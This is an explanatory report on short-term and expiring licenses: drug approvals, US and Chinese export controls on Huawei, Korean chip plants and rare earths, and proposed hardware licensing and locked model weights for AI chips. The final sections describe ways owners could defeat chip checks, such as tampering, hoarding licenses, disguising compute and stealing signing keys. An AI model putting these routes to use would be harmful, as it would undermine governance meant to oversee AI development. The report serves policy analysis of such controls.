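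A fixed expiry date also affects how quickly a company produces the evidence. Suppose a conditionally approved drug earns $200m a year, and its maker thinks the trial has an even chance of failing, which would end the license. If the company can keep renewing while the trial runs, it gains about $100m by finishing a year late, because it collects the full $200m that year rather than an expected $100m. If the license lapses on the planned completion date unless the results are in, the same delay costs the company $100m, because it earns nothing that year when it could have expected $100m by finishing on time.

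Regulators rarely enforce a deadline that strictly, because trials also run late for innocent reasons, and patients would lose a drug that may work. Japan gave Terumo its extra three years, and the EU keeps renewing licenses. Requiring the trial to be under way before granting the license, as Congress now allows, avoids much of the problem, because the company has less left to delay and regulators do not have to threaten patients' supply to get results.

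An expiry date does not make a trial produce evidence any sooner. A one-year term is too short for a four-year trial, though it might suit tests that a company can finish in weeks, as an AI developer often can. Refusing renewal also cannot reverse treatment already given. It can cut off the supply of Translarna, which patients take every day, but a patient who has had HeartSheet cells placed on the heart keeps them.

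## How have short-term export licenses worked?

Dual-use goods, such as machine tools, encryption software and advanced chips, are commercial products that also have military uses. Most industrial countries require companies to get a license to export them. Between 2019 and 2026, the United States and China both granted much shorter export permissions than usual for equipment, factories and minerals that the other side badly needed.

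The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licenses. Under BIS's *Part 750*, a license usually lasts four years. Licenses for goods in short supply last one year, and an emergency license expires by the end of the month after the one in which it is issued. A license for goods also limits the quantity and dollar value of exports, so an exporter can use it up before it expires.

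BIS can revoke any license without notice, so an expiry date adds little to its legal power. A short term mainly helps BIS avoid an open confrontation. If BIS revokes a large company's license, the company's government will probably protest, but BIS can leave a renewal application unanswered without announcing a decision. No timely-renewal rule keeps an export license in force while the application is pending, so the old license can expire before BIS answers.

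### Huawei, 90 days at a time

On 16 May 2019, BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, on its Entity List, along with 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. Suppliers then needed a license to send these companies anything covered by American export rules. Four days later, BIS lifted part of the ban for 90 days. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) let any supplier do four things without applying:

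- maintain networks that were already running, under contracts signed by 16 May;
- support phones that were already on the market;
- tell Huawei about security flaws in its products;
- work with Huawei on 5G standards in international bodies.

The Commerce Department said in *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) that the license would give operators "time to make other arrangements". The operators included small phone companies in rural America, which had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap.

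BIS issued the Huawei license for 90 days, but extensions kept it in force for almost 15 months. BIS announced the first extension on 19 August 2019, the day the license was due to expire, and listed 46 more Huawei affiliates at the same time, according to the law firm Willkie's *Department of Commerce extends temporary general license* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced another 90 days that November, saying that customers in remote areas would otherwise be "left in the dark" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). Further extensions took the license to 1 April, 15 May and 13 August 2020. In March 2020, BIS asked the public to comment on future extensions, according to a rule reproduced by Visual Compliance (2020), an export-compliance service. BIS let the license lapse that August and kept only a narrow permission for security research, with no end date.

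The license immediately gave the Commerce Department what it wanted by keeping rural networks running. But it gave the department no leverage over Huawei, because the department extended it for the sake of American customers and asked Huawei for almost nothing in return. The main new demand, added in the August 2019 extension, was that suppliers obtain a signed certification from the Huawei company they were dealing with. Rural operators also did not use the 15 months to remove their Huawei equipment. Most waited for public money, and Congress was still filling a $3 billion funding gap in the replacement program in December 2024.

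Huawei worked to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. Its inventories grew from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to about 167 billion a year later. Its purchases from American companies also rose, from about $11 billion to $18.7 billion, because many suppliers found that they could still legally sell it products made abroad with little American content. Analysts who took apart a flagship phone that Huawei launched in September 2019 found hardly any American parts. The 90-day license explains very little of this, because it never covered parts for new products. Huawei was reacting to the Entity List, which had no end date.

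A short grace period did cause hoarding in 2020. That May, BIS barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips to Huawei's designs without a license, but allowed 120 days for chips already in production. Huawei took delivery of as many as it could, and its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in September that the last of them had only just arrived. The stock delayed the damage, but Huawei's revenue still fell by 29% in 2021. Huawei had good reason to believe this deadline, and chips can be stockpiled, unlike the maintenance and software updates that the 90-day license covered.

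### Korean chip factories in China

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, the world's two largest makers of memory chips, produce many of those chips in China with American tools. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licenses for a wide range of chipmaking equipment sent to China but gave the two companies a waiver. A year later, BIS extended the waiver by updating their status as validated end users, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This status has no expiry date and lets suppliers ship listed items to an approved foreign factory without a license for each order. BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies.

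On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would end validated end-user status for the Korean-owned plants on 31 December. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that this would produce 1,000 more license applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork. That is about half an hour per application, which covers filling in the form but not the negotiation that follows. The Commerce Department also said that month that it did not plan to license equipment that would expand or upgrade chip plants in China. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

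Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year licenses for 2026 just in time. Reuters reported the approvals on 30 December 2025 (via The Standard, Hong Kong). TSMC announced a similar license a few days later.

Within four months, the US government gained the power to review each factory's planned purchases every year and to stop an expansion without revoking anything. It did this with SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, which makes NAND flash storage memory. SK Hynix built a cleanroom there in 2023 and now wants to fill it with American tools. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reported on 4 November that the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request. SK Hynix argues that using a room it has already built is not an expansion. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, reportedly held to the policy of August 2025 at a meeting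 in late October.

The cleanroom is a clear case of hold-up. SK Hynix spent the money on it when it didn't need a license for each tool, and now it can't earn anything from the room without American consent. But the company has leverage, because its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two chip plants in Marcy, New York. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Solidigm needs the income from a larger Dalian plant to pay for them. Its executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, and one source said the officials were eager to find a solution.

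The company has its own deadline, because a federal tax credit for chip plants expires at the end of 2026. At a 35% rate, the credit would be worth nearly $16 billion if all of the $45 billion qualified. Each week that the Commerce Department delays leaves SK Hynix less time to bargain, but it also puts at risk an investment that the administration wants. It is unclear which side has more leverage, but the case shows that an export license can quickly become part of a negotiation about something other than security.

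A separate 2027 license for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant was also still under negotiation in early November, eight weeks before the 2026 license was due to end. Without the new license, the plant would keep its existing tools but could no longer receive controlled American equipment.

Samsung and SK Hynix have sped up their spending on Chinese plants. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that they were buying more equipment through 2027 even though their future access to Western tools had become less predictable. Some of this may be hoarding, but the analysts Reuters consulted pointed to competition from American, Taiwanese and Chinese rivals and to enormous demand for memory from AI data centers, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Both companies would probably have increased their spending in 2026 under any license.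 Samsung said it was upgrading "in close cooperation with Washington", which suggests that officials have allowed some improvements despite the policy against upgrades.

Samsung and SK Hynix were also testing Chinese tools by August 2026. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Japan Times report that the companies feared losing spare parts for the American machines they already had. The fear is reasonable, because a factory that buys ten years' worth of tools in one year will still be in trouble if the parts stop coming. Neither company has decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale. Apart from licensing, price is a reason to try them, since Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, reported that they cost 20–30% less than Western tools.

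The yearly term may be only part of the reason for these tests. A four-year license would have made the supply of parts more predictable, and the companies would probably have felt less urgency. But they had lost an open-ended status on four months' notice, so a longer license from the same agency might not have reassured them much. The Commerce Department's refusal to permit expansion would also have limited them under a license of any length.

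The policy also has a diplomatic downside. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes how the Chinese state newspaper Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee argues that Washington is putting a heavy commercial burden on the companies whose investment it needs.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets found in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

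In April 2025, soon after the United States announced steep tariffs, China began requiring an export license for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. An ordinary Chinese dual-use license covers a single export to a single user and lasts at most a year, and officials may take up to 45 working days to decide on an application. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. Several European car-parts suppliers also stopped production lines. By early June, China had approved only about a quarter of the European industry's applications.

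The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that China was shortening licenses for American carmakers and manufacturers to six months. The new license requirement and officials' slow processing of applications had already stopped Ford's production for a week, so the six-month limit cannot have caused the stoppage.

China gained a lot in about three months. In late May the United States had restricted exports to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane. It lifted those restrictions by early July, after the two governments agreed that China would resume rare earth exports. The six-month licenses let China make that concession without giving up its threat to cut off supply, because American buyers would have to reapply before the end of the year.

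In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export-control list and announced that it would also control foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks after China's announcement, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the October measures for a year.

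Buyers responded by stockpiling. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against this and were limiting the volumes they approved. Magnet exports had by then recovered past the previous year's level, so companies could get enough to run their factories but found it harder to build a reserve.

The United States also began paying for its own supply. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. It guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years, well above the market price. MP Materials plans to start production at a large new magnet plant in 2028. A Canadian company opened a magnet plant in Estonia in September 2025. In February 2026, the Trump administration announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion,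 funded mostly by a government loan.

A refusal hurts within weeks, but new mines and plants take years to build. India needed about three years to replace American fuel at Tarapur, and it only had to find another seller. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports took more than a decade to fall from about 90% to about 60%. An issuer in China's position can therefore expect strong leverage for several years, and then less each time it uses the threat.

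The April 2025 controls would have started this investment even without six-month licenses. After seeing production lines stop, no buyer would have relied on a Chinese license again just because it lasted four years. The licenses' short term probably kept managers aware of the danger, but it is impossible to say how much extra investment that produced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had also begun issuing longer, general licenses to some customers, each covering a year of shipments to one buyer.

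As of early December 2026, exporters still need licenses for the seven metals controlled in April 2025, but the October 2025 measures remain suspended. According to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), the suspension covers six official notices on rare earths, certain superhard materials, and some products and technology for lithium batteries.

### Suspended controls with an end date

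The truce of 2025 produced a different kind of short-term permission. Each government suspended its new controls until a stated date, and they return if nobody acts by then. Companies don't apply for anything and can't earn a renewal by behaving well, because renewal depends on how trade talks are going. The arrangement therefore puts pressure on the other government but not on the conduct of individual companies.

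The main American example is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. A supplier would have to find out who owns each of its customers, and who owns those owners. The United States suspended the rule for a year as its part of the truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had extended its own suspension to the same day.

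China also banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. A separate ban on sales to the American military has stayed in force.

In both countries, officials tend to renew short permissions at the last moment.

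| Permission | Due to end | Renewal became public | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's temporary license | 19 August 2019 | the same day | 3 months |
| Korean factories' access to US tools | 31 December 2025 | 30 December | 1 year |
| US suspension of the Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 5 November | 2 months |
| China's suspension of its October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 9 November | 2 months |
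| China's suspension of its gallium and germanium ban | 27 November 2026 | 24 November | 2 months |

Companies could not plan on such short notice. If a magnet maker needs ten weeks to fill an order and starts when China announces a two-month extension, the suspension will end before the goods are ready to ship. Buyers have to order in the hope of another extension or pay for stock in advance.

Late renewals also make it harder for governments to judge each other's intentions, which is why Petrie and colleagues wanted rival states to renew early. With one to four days' notice, Washington and Beijing had little time to tell a deliberate lapse from slow paperwork. Observers also disagreed about what the two-month extension meant. Global Rift saw it as a reminder of who can cut off supply. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, called the renewed suspension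 of the gallium ban a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Each government got relief from the other's controls within about six weeks of announcing its own, and both kept their controls ready for use. Companies bear most of the burden, because they have to prepare for rules that may never apply. The Foreign Policy In Focus article describes compliance officers in Seoul, Singapore and Seattle building systems to check ownership in case the Affiliates Rule returned. In that sense the rule has had some effect while suspended, since a company that has built such a system may well avoid the customers it flags.

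The shorter extensions also reduce what either side can offer. The year-long suspension of controls at the start of the truce was worth a good deal to manufacturers, but a two-month suspension is worth much less because few companies will sign a long contract or cancel plans for a new supplier based on it. A government that wants concessions in return for a suspension has to make it long enough for companies to use.

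### Slow decisions

Exporters complain about slow decisions even when the license they want would last four years. Under BIS's rules, the government must decide on an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. Other departments have 30 days to comment, and BIS treats silence as no objection. But the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant, negotiating changes with it, checking the buyer or seeking assurances from a foreign government. An application can therefore stay open for a year without the government breaking the 90-day rule.

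The US-China Business Council surveyed its members, who sell to China, in July 2026. Two-thirds had license applications pending for more than 90 days, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. While waiting, 73% had lost a deal to a Chinese competitor. The council lobbies for exporters, and members who had lost sales had the most reason to answer, so the true figures may be lower. Most of these applications were presumably for ordinary licenses, so the survey shows that delay can lose sales even when license terms aren't short. If customers turned to Chinese suppliers while they waited, the delay also did little for American security.

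An undecided application also leaves the applicant with fewer rights than a refused one. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its legal grounds and, where security permits, its specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal after a final refusal. SK Hynix has had none of these rights over the Dalian cleanroom, because the Commerce Department has not refused the application.

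Delay and short terms make each other worse. Suppose a manufacturer uses 10 tonnes of magnets a month under a six-month license, and the next license arrives three months late. To keep working through the gap, it must have bought 90 tonnes during the six months while using only 60, which is 50% more than it needed. Under a four-year license, the same gap would require only 6% more. The general rule is simple:

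extra purchases = length of the gap ÷ term of the license

| Gap before the next license | Four-year license | One-year license | Six-month license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| 3 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 months | 25% | 100% | 200% |

Six-month licenses would not create this reason to hoard if the authority always decided on time, but even one-year licenses will cause heavy hoarding if it takes a year to decide. The Commerce Department put the Korean factories on yearly licenses when many exporters were waiting more than a year for a decision. It has so far handled the factories' licenses faster, but they have no guarantee that this will continue.

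This calculation covers only late renewals. A buyer that fears a refusal needs enough stock to last until it finds another supplier. If a new magnet plant takes three years to build, the manufacturer in the example would need 360 tonnes, six times what it uses during one license. Few companies could afford that much, and a license that also limits quantity would not allow it. The buyer could then only help pay for the new plant or do what the issuer wants in the meantime.

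Quantity limits are the obvious remedy for hoarding, and both countries use them. But they also leave buyers without a stockpile to cover delays. If officials approve only as much as a factory uses and then renew its license three months late, the factory will stand idle for three months, even if nobody meant to refuse the renewal.

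## Can chips and model weights be made to depend on a current license?

An AI chip keeps working after the export license it was sold under expires. Engineers have therefore proposed building a license check into the chip, so that it stops working when its license runs out. Some designs also cover model weights, so that an owner could store them but not use them without an approved chip.

### How a chip could check its license

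Researchers call the simplest design offline licensing. A chip works only while it holds an unspent, digitally signed license, which it can check without a network connection. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and others proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then described a version that chipmakers might be able to add to chips they had already sold.

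In this design, a license is a small file that carries the regulator's permission to one chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of work. The regulator signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, through a web portal or even by email. If the owner is entitled to use them, the regulator signs a license for each chip.
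2. When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) is genuine, and looks for a stored license. It accepts the license only if the signature is authentic, the identity number is its own, the allowance makes sense and the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
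4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and computes nothing until the owner supplies one.

The regulator renews by signing more licenses and refuses by doing nothing. It never has to connect to the chip, so the design also works on machines that the owner keeps offline. An ordinary timely-renewal rule, which keeps an old license legally valid while a renewal application is pending, would not keep such a chip running, so the regulator would have to sign a temporary license for every chip whose renewal was late.

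Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace everything a chip does. All AI chips can count them, and the count shows roughly how long a chip has been running, whatever it was doing. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-center chip. One drawback is that the chip loses any unused cycles when it powers down.

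The design relies on security features that many chips already have.

| Hardware feature | What it is for | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops the owner from loading altered firmware, or an old version without the license check | High |
| Protected permanent memory | Holds the chip's identity and the record of spent licenses | High |
| Attestation (signed reports by the chip about itself) | Shows the regulator which firmware the chip runs and which licenses it has used | Medium |
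| Several meters | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Shows inspectors that someone has opened the chip, or disables it | Medium |

Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip implies that it has both of the features Petrie rates as highly important, but does not show how much protected memory is free. That could limit how short a license can be. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years needs licenses that last at least 18 days on average. With 30 spare bits, the average would have to be at least about two months. A regulator that wanted shorter terms could instead sign a fresh request that the chip produces each time it needs permission. The chip would then need no record of old licenses, but its owner would need regular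 contact with the regulator.

Failed license renewals could disrupt training on large clusters. If 100,000 chips are working on one training run and one renewal in 10,000 fails, ten chips stop. Chips in a training run usually work in step, so the developer would need spares or lose time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat licensing on this scale as an open research question. They also point out that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced speed instead of stopping completely. Similarly, Intel already sells server processors that work without a license, and customers can buy licenses to unlock extra features.

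### Licenses that several governments sign

Offline licensing turns a whole chip on or off. In 2025, Petrie and three colleagues proposed going further with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Their design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could inspect everything entering or leaving the chip. Tampering would wipe the secret keys inside.

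The second processor could require a license for one kind of work. A developer might need a license only for very large training runs, and receive one for a limited time after passing an audit. If it lapsed, the chips would follow baseline rules, which might still let them run in small clusters or run models that the authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips serving customers could run under these rules permanently, so that only developers had to apply for licenses. This fallback would reduce the authority's leverage somewhat, as the unlicensed tier of the American 3.5 GHz band does. The baseline rules would also be hard to correct, because an owner who wanted to keep a loophole could decline to install the update that closed it.

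FlexHEG licenses could carry the signatures of several governments, so that none of them controlled the chips alone. The number of signatures the chip requires then matters greatly. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing any given renewal.

| Signatures the chip requires | Refusals needed to stop the chip | Keys a forger would have to steal | Chance of a stop at each renewal |
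|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% |

If five governments control licensing, requiring only one signature lets a single lenient government license anything, while requiring all five lets a single hostile one block every license. Requiring three prevents both, but governments do not decide independently, and three allies could shut down the other two's chips by refusing to sign.

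*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also applies expiry to the rules inside the chip. In the basic scheme, a small group of major states must all sign each update to the rules, and each update lasts perhaps three months. A chip without a current update locks down or falls back on the baseline rules. To keep one state from extracting concessions by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the old rules when the group cannot agree on new ones. In a group of three, however, two states would form a majority and could threaten the third. A majority could also agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, but they leave the details to further research.

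They also consider welcoming the veto. If each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power, states that were behind in AI could press the leaders to slow down or share technology. This would be leverage over governments, and the renewal of a developer's license would depend little on its own conduct.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" proposal of 2025, would use offline licensing to allow an emergency halt. Licenses could renew automatically in normal times, but the licensing authority could refuse renewal for a chip that had moved to a prohibited country or come under a banned user's control. In an emergency, it could stop renewing licenses for everybody. Because a general pause would halt careful and careless developers alike, only the individual refusals could give the authority leverage over developers' conduct.

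### A license for 30 days or for a number of operations

The authority could limit a license by time or by the amount of computing a chip may do. The difference is large because AI clusters are so fast. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. The cluster performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

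A training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model, would take about 29 days and fit inside one 30-day license. The authority would make decisions only before and after the run. If the developer raised its utilization to 60%, the run would take 19 days.

If a license limited operations, the developer would gain nothing from higher utilization, but the authority would have to consider the size of the cluster when setting the limit. The table compares a 30-day license with one that allows each chip 10^20 operations, which a chip would use up in 2.9 days at 40% utilization.

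| Chips in the cluster | Days for a run of 10^26 operations | 30-day licenses per chip | Licenses of 10^20 operations per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 | 2 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |

A million chips could finish the run on one license each, whichever kind the authority used. The authority would have to limit each chip's license to 10^19 operations, about seven hours of computing, to keep a cluster of that size from exceeding 10^25 operations without a new decision.

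Such small allowances would mostly inconvenience customers, because a meter that counts operations does not distinguish training a model from answering a customer's question, and most AI computing goes into running models. Petrie and colleagues would therefore count the computing that went into each model. Each enclosure would attach to every intermediate result a record of how much computing had gone into it, and the next chip would add its own work to the total. The records would follow the model from its random starting point to the finished weights. The authority could then license a training run of 10^26 operations without limiting how many questions the same chips answered. The method is unfinished, partly because a developer might disguise the results of earlier computing as ordinary training data.

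O'Gara and colleagues list running time, energy, data moved to and from memory, and several kinds of arithmetic as things a license could meter. Counting only floating-point operations would miss integer arithmetic, which can also do the matrix multiplication that AI depends on. Energy and clock cycles are harder to evade, but the authority would learn less from them about the work being done.

An owner can also stockpile operations licenses. Petrie's licenses have no expiry date and an idle chip uses none of its allowance, so an owner could save several licenses and keep computing after the authority had stopped issuing them. Petrie would issue new licenses only to chips that can prove they have used their old ones. An expiry date would be simpler, because a 30-day license runs out even if the chip is idle, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back, with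 its own secure power supply. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed license with both a budget and an expiry date, and a chip that stops at whichever comes first. This is probably the best answer, because the date would limit hoarding and the budget would make a developer that used its chips heavily return sooner for a new decision.

### What a lapse would do to model weights

Stopping a chip leaves the weights on a storage drive, ready to run on other machines. A license lapse would have a lasting effect only if the weights were useless outside approved hardware.

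Encryption could make the use of model weights depend on a current license, a method that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls model locking. The chips that train the model encrypt its weights before the weights leave the chips, and only chips with the right key can decrypt them. A customer such as a hospital or bank could then hold a model on its own machines without being able to read, copy or change it. If the customer's license lapsed, the authority could withhold the key or let the approved chips stop working, and the customer would be left with encrypted weights it couldn't use.

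The protection has to start when training starts and cover every copy, including the backups developers make during training. A lapsed license could not disable unprotected copies, published weights or models trained on ordinary chips, so a licensing scheme for weights could cover only models trained after the hardware was in place.

Model locking would also do little to stop a developer from misusing its own model. The developer must be able to run the model on its training chips to test it, so it could also use the model there without releasing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concedes this and recommends combining locked weights with limits on training. An expiring license on the developer's chips would also restrict internal use, because those chips would stop working if the license lapsed.

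The same hardware could make access permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe giving another country a model that its developer can neither inspect in use nor take back, in return for assurance that nobody will alter the model or pass it on. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on an American model would probably prefer this to a license it had to renew every month, which would limit what an exporter could demand.

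### Ending access through cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. Because the provider controls the machines, it can close a developer's account the same day the license lapses, without any special hardware.

A regulator could use the records that providers already keep for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type and number of chips a customer uses, the hours, the network connections and the power drawn. Providers could track each customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator when they reached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In one test on cluster data, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide what they are doing.

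The 10^26 run in the earlier example would use about 69 million chip-hours. If the developer rented equally from four providers, each would see a quarter of that, and a warning set at half the threshold would never go off. Regulators would have to combine the providers' records and require all of them to check who their customers are. Ansari thinks such checks can be built with ordinary engineering and expects coordinating providers and countries to be the hard part.

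Closing an account also does nothing about weights the customer has already downloaded. It doesn't work on a developer that owns its data centers either, since that developer would have to cut itself off. Cloud licensing therefore works best on smaller companies that rent from large providers, while a license check in the chip would matter most for companies with their own machines and for chips sold abroad.

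### How ready the methods are in 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a rough version of offline licensing in three months and a sturdier one in six, and could put it on existing chips within a year. Better-protected hardware would take two to four years. Published assessments of the methods vary widely.

| Method | Assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Usable now | Ansari |
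| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Ansari |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Within a year, with low resistance to tampering | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Metering built into the chip | Needs research and development | Ansari |
| Locked model weights | One to five years | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| FlexHEGs | Several years | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |

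Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, they would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Until then, buyers could stockpile new chips sold without a license check.

A firmware update would be quicker because it could reach chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier access to future chips. Those incentives would work on an American cloud company that buys new chips every year but would have little effect on a smuggler.

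The protection a chip needs against tampering depends on who owns it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who spend little on attacks and fear discovery, owners who spend heavily but in secret, and states that do not care who finds out. Firmware protections might be enough for a law-abiding company, but regulators can usually control such a company with an ordinary legal license. A check inside the chip adds most where the law cannot reach, and owners there have the strongest motive and the most money to defeat it. Ansari argues that complete tamper-proofing is unrealistic, so designers should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. Detecting tampering this way requires someone to inspect the chips.

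Location checks are further along. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes detours, so the real distance is usually much shorter. Several servers can narrow the location to roughly a country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also reports demonstrations on them.

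In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. By 30 November 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use the software to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Congress is considering making such measures compulsory. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and that the bill does not require the inspections to be unannounced. Scheduled inspections were also a weakness of the American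 animal-welfare rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but Nvidia's own requirement for foreign cloud companies makes his account more plausible. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

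The Chip Security Act would help the government find a diverted chip but would not stop the chip from working. The draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. A license that lapsed because no official had acted might break that rule. Foster wants to go further, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

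### The objection to kill switches

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejects controls of this kind. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, argues that hardware that lets someone else disable a chip would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and lists hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips. It compares such hardware to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and its existence undermined users' confidence.

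Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable, but the security argument still needs an answer. Designers would put license checks only on specialized data-center chips, which by one estimate made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so scanners and game consoles would be exempt. But a hospital that used an AI model hosted in a data center could still lose access to it if the data center's licenses lapsed.

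An expiring license also fails differently from a switch that receives a stop command. A thief who stole the regulator's key could sign false licenses to run unlicensed chips, but those licenses would not shut down anyone else's. To shut down chips, an attacker would have to keep the regulator from issuing licenses until the owners ran out. Owners could protect themselves with a reserve of licenses, but each day of protection would also delay the effect of a regulator's refusal to renew by a day. With 30-day licenses and two in reserve, a data center could survive an outage of at least 60 days, but a refusal could take up to 90 days to stop it.

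The chipmaker's signing key is a more serious single point of failure, because anyone who held it could make altered firmware look genuine. This danger already exists, since the H100 checks at startup that its firmware is authentic. Offline licensing would make the key more valuable to steal.

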